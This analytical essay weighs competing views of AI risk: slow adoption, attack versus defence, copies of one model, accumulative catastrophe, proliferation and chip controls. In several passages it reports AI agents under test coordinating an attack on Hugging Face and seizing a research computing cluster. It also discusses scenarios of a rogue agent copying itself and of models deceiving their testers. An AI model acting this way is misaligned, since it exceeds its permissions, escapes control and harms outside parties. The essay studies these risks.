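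Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as judging who will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex systems are harder to test. For example, the company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

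Many people can also use a technology without using it much. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

Since then, adoption has probably moved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. They wrote that they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, yet all the major American banks now use AI agents in areas such as payments. But several banks restricted their agents soon after the attack on Hugging Face, showing the kind of caution the pair predicted. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly, along with five of Narayanan and Kapoor's other claims.

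Slow adoption would limit only some kinds of harm. It would protect people from failures of AI systems, because fewer people would depend on any one system. It would do much less to stop an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, noting that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything.

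Slow adoption also did nothing to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the agents that carried it out. The attack is a small counterexample to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier claim that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it.

The attack also counts against their comparison between AI accidents and nuclear power. They argue that a country with lax safety rules suffers most of the resulting accidents itself, so countries have little reason to compete by cutting safety. But Hugging Face was harmed by a test that another company ran, and fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident spread to other countries.

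### Attack and defence

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on defences outside the model to counter deliberate misuse. They think developers can't build a model that is useful but impossible to misuse, because harm depends on context. For example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the sender is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft whether a person or a model wrote the email. For biological weapons, they favour screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling dangerous materials.

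Narayanan and Kapoor find some support in the history of software. For years, automated tools have found flaws in programs on a scale that no person could match. Anyone, including criminals, could download many of these tools, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet was less reassuring, since teenagers could bring down major websites before defences improved.

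Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI will often favour attackers. A vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute than a pathogen takes to spread. A power station may run for years on software with known flaws, because its operators cannot shut it down for an update or the supplier has gone out of business. The defender has to find every flaw, because an attacker needs only one. The three authors accept that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend.

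The two sides agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both worry about hospitals, schools and power grids with weak defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would spend money on protecting those systems, and Hendrycks and his colleagues would also keep the most dangerous AI away from attackers. If thousands of hospitals share a flaw that nobody fixes, one person with an AI agent might attack them all in a day. AI's effect would then be concentrated even if the hospitals had never adopted it.

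### One system, many copies

A company that wants more skilled workers normally has to find, train and pay them, but if it has an AI system that can do the job, it can run more copies. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, which would nominally equal the labour of a million researchers. Even if the time needed for experiments limited the overall speedup to tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a similar acceleration, in which AI produces a century of technological progress in a decade.

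The economist Matt Clancy saw a safeguard in large teams, whose members can report a plan or refuse to help. Obedient copies of an AI would remove that safeguard, so one decision by whoever commanded them could do far more damage.

The copies could also act as a single actor without anyone commanding them, depending on how alike they behave. Suppose each of 10,000 copies has a 1 per cent chance of turning against its operator. If the chances are independent, about 100 copies will turn, and the operator can use the other 9,900 to stop them. If all the copies respond in the same way to the same situation, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 10,000 turn at once, leaving the operator no copies to stop them with.

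The evidence from Hugging Face falls between these cases. About 700 of the 1,200 agents that exchanged messages joined the attack, and about 500 did not. They ran on several models and had different exercises, so this was not a clean test of identical copies. It shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate without being told to, but also that sharing a message board doesn't automatically make them act as one.

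Copying a model costs almost nothing, but computing power limits how many copies anyone can run. If each copy needed one $30,000 chip, 10,000 copies would need $300 million of chips, while a criminal seeking advice from one copy would need only one chip. Most people could therefore run only a few copies, and mainly companies and governments could run thousands. The main exception is stolen computing power. OpenAI's agents gained control of one of the company's research clusters, so owners may not always keep control of their chips.

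Hendrycks and colleagues also think one person could cause a catastrophe by releasing a single capable agent without safeguards. In their scenario, the agent steals money, copies itself to other data centres, hacks humanoid robots, and uses them to spread biological weapons. They concede that ChaosGPT, an early attempt at a malicious agent, achieved nothing. Every later step in the scenario also depends on abilities that no system has yet combined, and the copies would still need computers to run on.

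Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that organisations would give real power to an AI system with dangerous goals. They imagine asking a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. They regard deception, where a system behaves well in tests and badly afterwards, as an engineering problem, and think developers can study and detect it.

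Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth before further measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a low priority. Until the research is finished, a risk that may be zero still adds to expected harm. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the yearly risk is 1 per cent and a 90 per cent chance that it is zero, the expected risk is 0.1 per cent a year. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that nobody has a sound basis for the 10 per cent. That is a fair objection to the number, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero.

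### Decisive and accumulating catastrophe

Many small harms can add up to a catastrophe, just as a single act can cause one. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes by which AI could end civilisation. On the "decisive" route, an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Her main example is a superintelligent system that escapes human control. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken markets, governments and public trust over the years, until a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

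The smaller disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses. Most writers treat these as social problems and discuss threats to human survival separately. Kasirzadeh argues that the social problems could add up to such a threat, because they make one another worse. A public that distrusts its government, for example, is less likely to follow official advice after a cyberattack on the water supply.

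As a made-up example, suppose a society can absorb a shock of 100 units. AI-related disruptions reduce this capacity by 5 units each year, and repairs restore 3. After ten years the society can still absorb 80 units, so it would survive a shock of 50. After thirty years it can absorb only 40, and the same shock would destroy it. If repairs restored 5 units a year, it would survive that shock in any year.

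In Kasirzadeh's slower route to collapse, the effect is dispersed because many people's actions over decades make the collapse possible, though the total harm could be as large as from a decisive event. The last cyberattack is only part of the cause, just as an assassin's pistol was only part of the cause of the deaths in the First World War.

Kasirzadeh leaves open how to set the thresholds at which society becomes too fragile, so nobody can yet use her hypothesis to judge how close we are to them. The hypothesis also holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, often within a generation, and a recovery between shocks would keep the damage from accumulating.

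Narayanan and Kapoor think their concerns are closer to the accumulative route than the decisive one. They worry about inequality, the decline of the free press and the concentration of power. But they doubt that these would end civilisation, and they blame companies' ordinary pursuit of profit more than attackers. They later wrote on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that they should have said more clearly that resilience (the ability to absorb harm and recover) matters for these diffuse risks as well as for catastrophes.

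Hendrycks and his colleagues mostly worry about decisive events, but they also describe a gradual risk. Companies that let AI make decisions outperform those that don't, so the others follow. People then forget how to do the work themselves, until switching the systems off would cause a disaster. Each choice is sensible, and nobody plans the result. The two risks could also combine, since a hostile AI system could much more easily take control of a society that already depended on it.

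Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack of Stanford University argue in *Today's AI Threat*, an essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), that nuclear winter is a better comparison for AI than the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack, because its effects would spread through the climate, farming and trade in ways that are hard to predict. They see a similar pattern in AI-generated disinformation and in social media algorithms that divide people. They also warn that thinking about AI in all-or-nothing terms could repeat some of the most dangerous habits of the nuclear arms race.

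Harm from disinformation might spread the way harm from a nuclear winter would, but it begins differently. One war would put the soot into the sky within days, so a few decisions would still cause almost all the deaths. Disinformation comes from millions of posts by people who may never have met, which makes its origin more like that of ordinary air pollution.

The comparison with nuclear weapons corrects the common mistake of ignoring AI's indirect harm. Famine could cause most of the deaths in a large nuclear war, and anyone who counts those deaths should count AI's indirect harm too.

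### Who can train a leading model, and who can copy one

Training the most capable models requires huge numbers of advanced chips, and very few companies can make them. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American company Nvidia dominates the design of these chips. This supply chain is more concentrated than uranium enrichment, which many countries can do.

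Possession of the chips is also concentrated. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) puts the combined American and Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at more than two-thirds. Private companies do most of the work on AI. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two. All nine holders of nuclear weapons are states, which have to consider retaliation against their own territory. Companies have different worries, such as lawsuits and competitors, and a government has to regulate them before it can rely on their restraint.

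Once a developer has trained a model, copies can spread very quickly. The model is a set of numbers, called weights, that fits on ordinary storage, and developers of "open" models publish the weights for anyone to download. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise write that the gap between the frontier and what the public can use is "at most a few months". By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to match the first American atomic bomb, and that gave the bomb to only one more country.

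Four months is too short for most defences. Many computer owners had still not installed the patch against the Slammer worm six months after its release, and the first fully tested Covid-19 vaccine in a Western country took almost 11 months to be approved. If an open model gained the ability to help people start a pandemic four months after a closed model did, governments would have time to warn hospitals and check suppliers, but probably not to prepare a new vaccine.

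The average lag may not apply to a particular danger. An open model could match a closed one at mathematics while remaining worse at laboratory work. Its developer might also remove dangerous knowledge from it or decide not to publish it. But Klyman and Piliero note that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little more. The developer can't withdraw the copy afterwards, whereas it could cut off a customer who used the model through its servers.

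### From falling prices to proliferation

Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, while matching last year's best model keeps getting cheaper. Better chips do more calculations for each dollar, and better methods need fewer calculations. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability first costs $C$ to train, and the price of that ability falls to a third each year. A group with a budget of $B$ can then afford to train its own after

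$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln 3}$$

years. If the model first costs $1 billion, a group with $100 million has to wait about two years, and a group with $1 million about six. If the price only halved each year, the second group would have to wait ten years.

Many people who expect dangerous AI to proliferate point to both this trend and the ease of copying AI systems. They argue that useful and harmful abilities develop together. A system that can design a treatment for a virus could also be of considerable help to someone making a weapon. At first only the richest developers have such a system. As the price falls, more companies can train one, and some will have weak security or choose to publish their weights. A thief needs to steal the weights from only one company, and nobody can recall them after that.

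On this view, AI spreads the means of harm most quickly where expertise is what attackers mainly lack. It would help attackers more with pathogens or hacking than with nuclear weapons, because advice can't replace a uranium enrichment plant. So AI could make other weapons easier to get while leaving nuclear weapons almost as concentrated as before.

Copying matters more in this argument than the falling price of training, at least while open models remain close to the frontier. Nobody needs to wait two or six years for a model to become affordable to train if someone else gives away a similar one after four months. If developers stopped publishing their best weights and protected them well, the falling price would become the main concern, because it would limit how long those measures could work.

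The argument is weakest in moving from having a model to being able to do harm with it. AI Frontiers compares AI to other ways of helping countries develop such weapons, such as training more physicists, and points out that nobody controls physics degrees the way they control weapons. The comparison understates the problem, because a physicist takes years to train and may refuse to help. But AI gave beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. Even if millions of people own a copy of a model, far fewer may be able to start a pandemic.

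Many people have AI models, but nobody has shown that any one person could kill thousands with a model. Nuclear weapons differ on both counts, since very few actors have a warhead and any of them can destroy a city with it.

### Testing the nuclear analogy in policy

Several leaders of AI companies have suggested an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. AI Frontiers rejects the model for three reasons. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Governments cannot withhold any input to AI the way they withhold enriched uranium. AI's military value also rises gradually, while even one old, simple nuclear bomb transforms a country's position.

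The second reason matters most for whether possession of AI can stay concentrated. Governments can run an export cartel only if they control something that others can't get elsewhere. AI Frontiers argues that chips don't meet this condition, because smugglers have already taken large numbers of them to China, Chinese companies will probably learn to make their own, and better methods reduce the number a developer needs. It favors bodies that set standards for particular uses, like the regulators of medicines and aviation.

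Klyman and Piliero accept part of the analogy with nuclear weapons, since both a bomb and a large AI model need physical inputs that few countries can produce. But they see no equivalent in AI to the line between civil and military nuclear work. A country can run reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, and the United States has sought such arrangements with nearly 50 countries. An AI system that helps chemists discover drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent, and an inspector would see no change in the equipment.

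One proposal is to limit how governments use AI rather than which AI systems they have. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other, without reducing either navy. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states are responsible for what their companies do in space. Rivals could also share safety technology, as the Americans shared the idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. These are sensible ways to reduce accidents between governments, but they would not restrain a private individual who has downloaded a model and has no reputation to protect.

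Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that governments should treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names each buyer, and buyers would have to report every resale. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras that reveal tampering. A chip could also time signals from several known points to work out which country it is in, and switch itself off if it had been smuggled abroad. Uranium can't do that, so chips may be easier to control in this respect.

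In other respects, AI chips are harder to track than uranium. The amount of uranium a bomb needs barely changes, while the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. Suppose that number falls to a third of its previous level each year, and inspectors begin by looking for groups of 10,000 chips. After two years they would have to find groups of about 1,100, and after four years groups of about 120. A data centre with 10,000 chips uses enough electricity to attract attention, but 120 chips could fit in an ordinary office.

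Chips are therefore a temporary chokepoint for reaching any given level of AI ability, but a longer-lasting one for staying at the frontier or running very large numbers of copies of a model. Chip controls would be most effective at preventing the uses of AI that could have the most concentrated effect, but would do little to stop one person from using a model already on a laptop.

Besides proposing controls on supply, Hendrycks and his colleagues think rival states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country a decisive advantage, or that might escape that country's control. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin by spying, then secretly corrupt a rival's training data, then attack its power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his colleagues doubt that anyone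 could hide or protect a large enough data centre, because building one underground would take three to five times as long and its staff could still betray it.

A nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate. The doctrine of attacking rivals' AI projects would instead require a state to act before its rival succeeded, while it was still unsure what the rival was building. It could easily attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The doctrine also assumes that dangerous AI will stay concentrated in a few visible places. If 120 chips were enough to build it, there would be too many targets to find. Bombing a rival's data centre might also lead to nuclear war.

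Narayanan and Kapoor object to restricting AI for a different reason. They argue that if only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, much of the economy will share the same flaws, as computers running Windows did when worms spread in the 2000s. Attempts to keep possession concentrated could therefore concentrate the effects of an accident too.

They also accept that the open models and wide access they favour could make a superintelligent system harder to control, if one turned out to be possible. A government that misjudges how concentrated AI's leverage is may therefore make the real problem worse. Some measures help in either case, including better protection for hospitals and power grids, early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a duty to report serious incidents.

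### What would change the answer

Narayanan and Kapoor say the speed of adoption is worth watching. Their case would weaken if banks, hospitals or armies handed important decisions to new AI systems within months, without first testing them in less critical work. It would weaken further if an AI incident spread through many organisations before anyone could contain it. A laboratory trial in which the newest models greatly increased beginners' success would count against their view that AI adds little to the existing danger of biological weapons.

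People who expect AI's effects to be concentrated should become less confident if agents grow much more capable over several years without causing larger incidents, or if defenders fix old flaws in hospitals and power stations faster than attackers with the same models exploit them. Experiments could test whether copies behave as one actor by giving thousands of identical agents the chance to join a harmless but forbidden project and counting how many refuse.

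Testing Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires a measure of resilience. One candidate is how long hospitals, payment systems and public services take to recover from disruptions of similar size. If recovery took longer each decade as AI use spread, that would support the hypothesis, though investigators would have to rule out other causes such as budget cuts. Stable or faster recovery would count against it.

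The lag between closed and open models is the most useful measure of how concentrated possession of AI is. If it grew to two years, controls on chips and weights would give defenders enough time to develop vaccines and replace old software. If it shrank to a few weeks, governments would have to assume that everyone had whatever the leading companies had. The first serious attack with AI will also help show whether controlling data centres can prevent such attacks. Those controls would not have stopped an attacker who used one downloaded model, but they might have stopped an attack that needed thousands of copies, because someone had to supply the chips.
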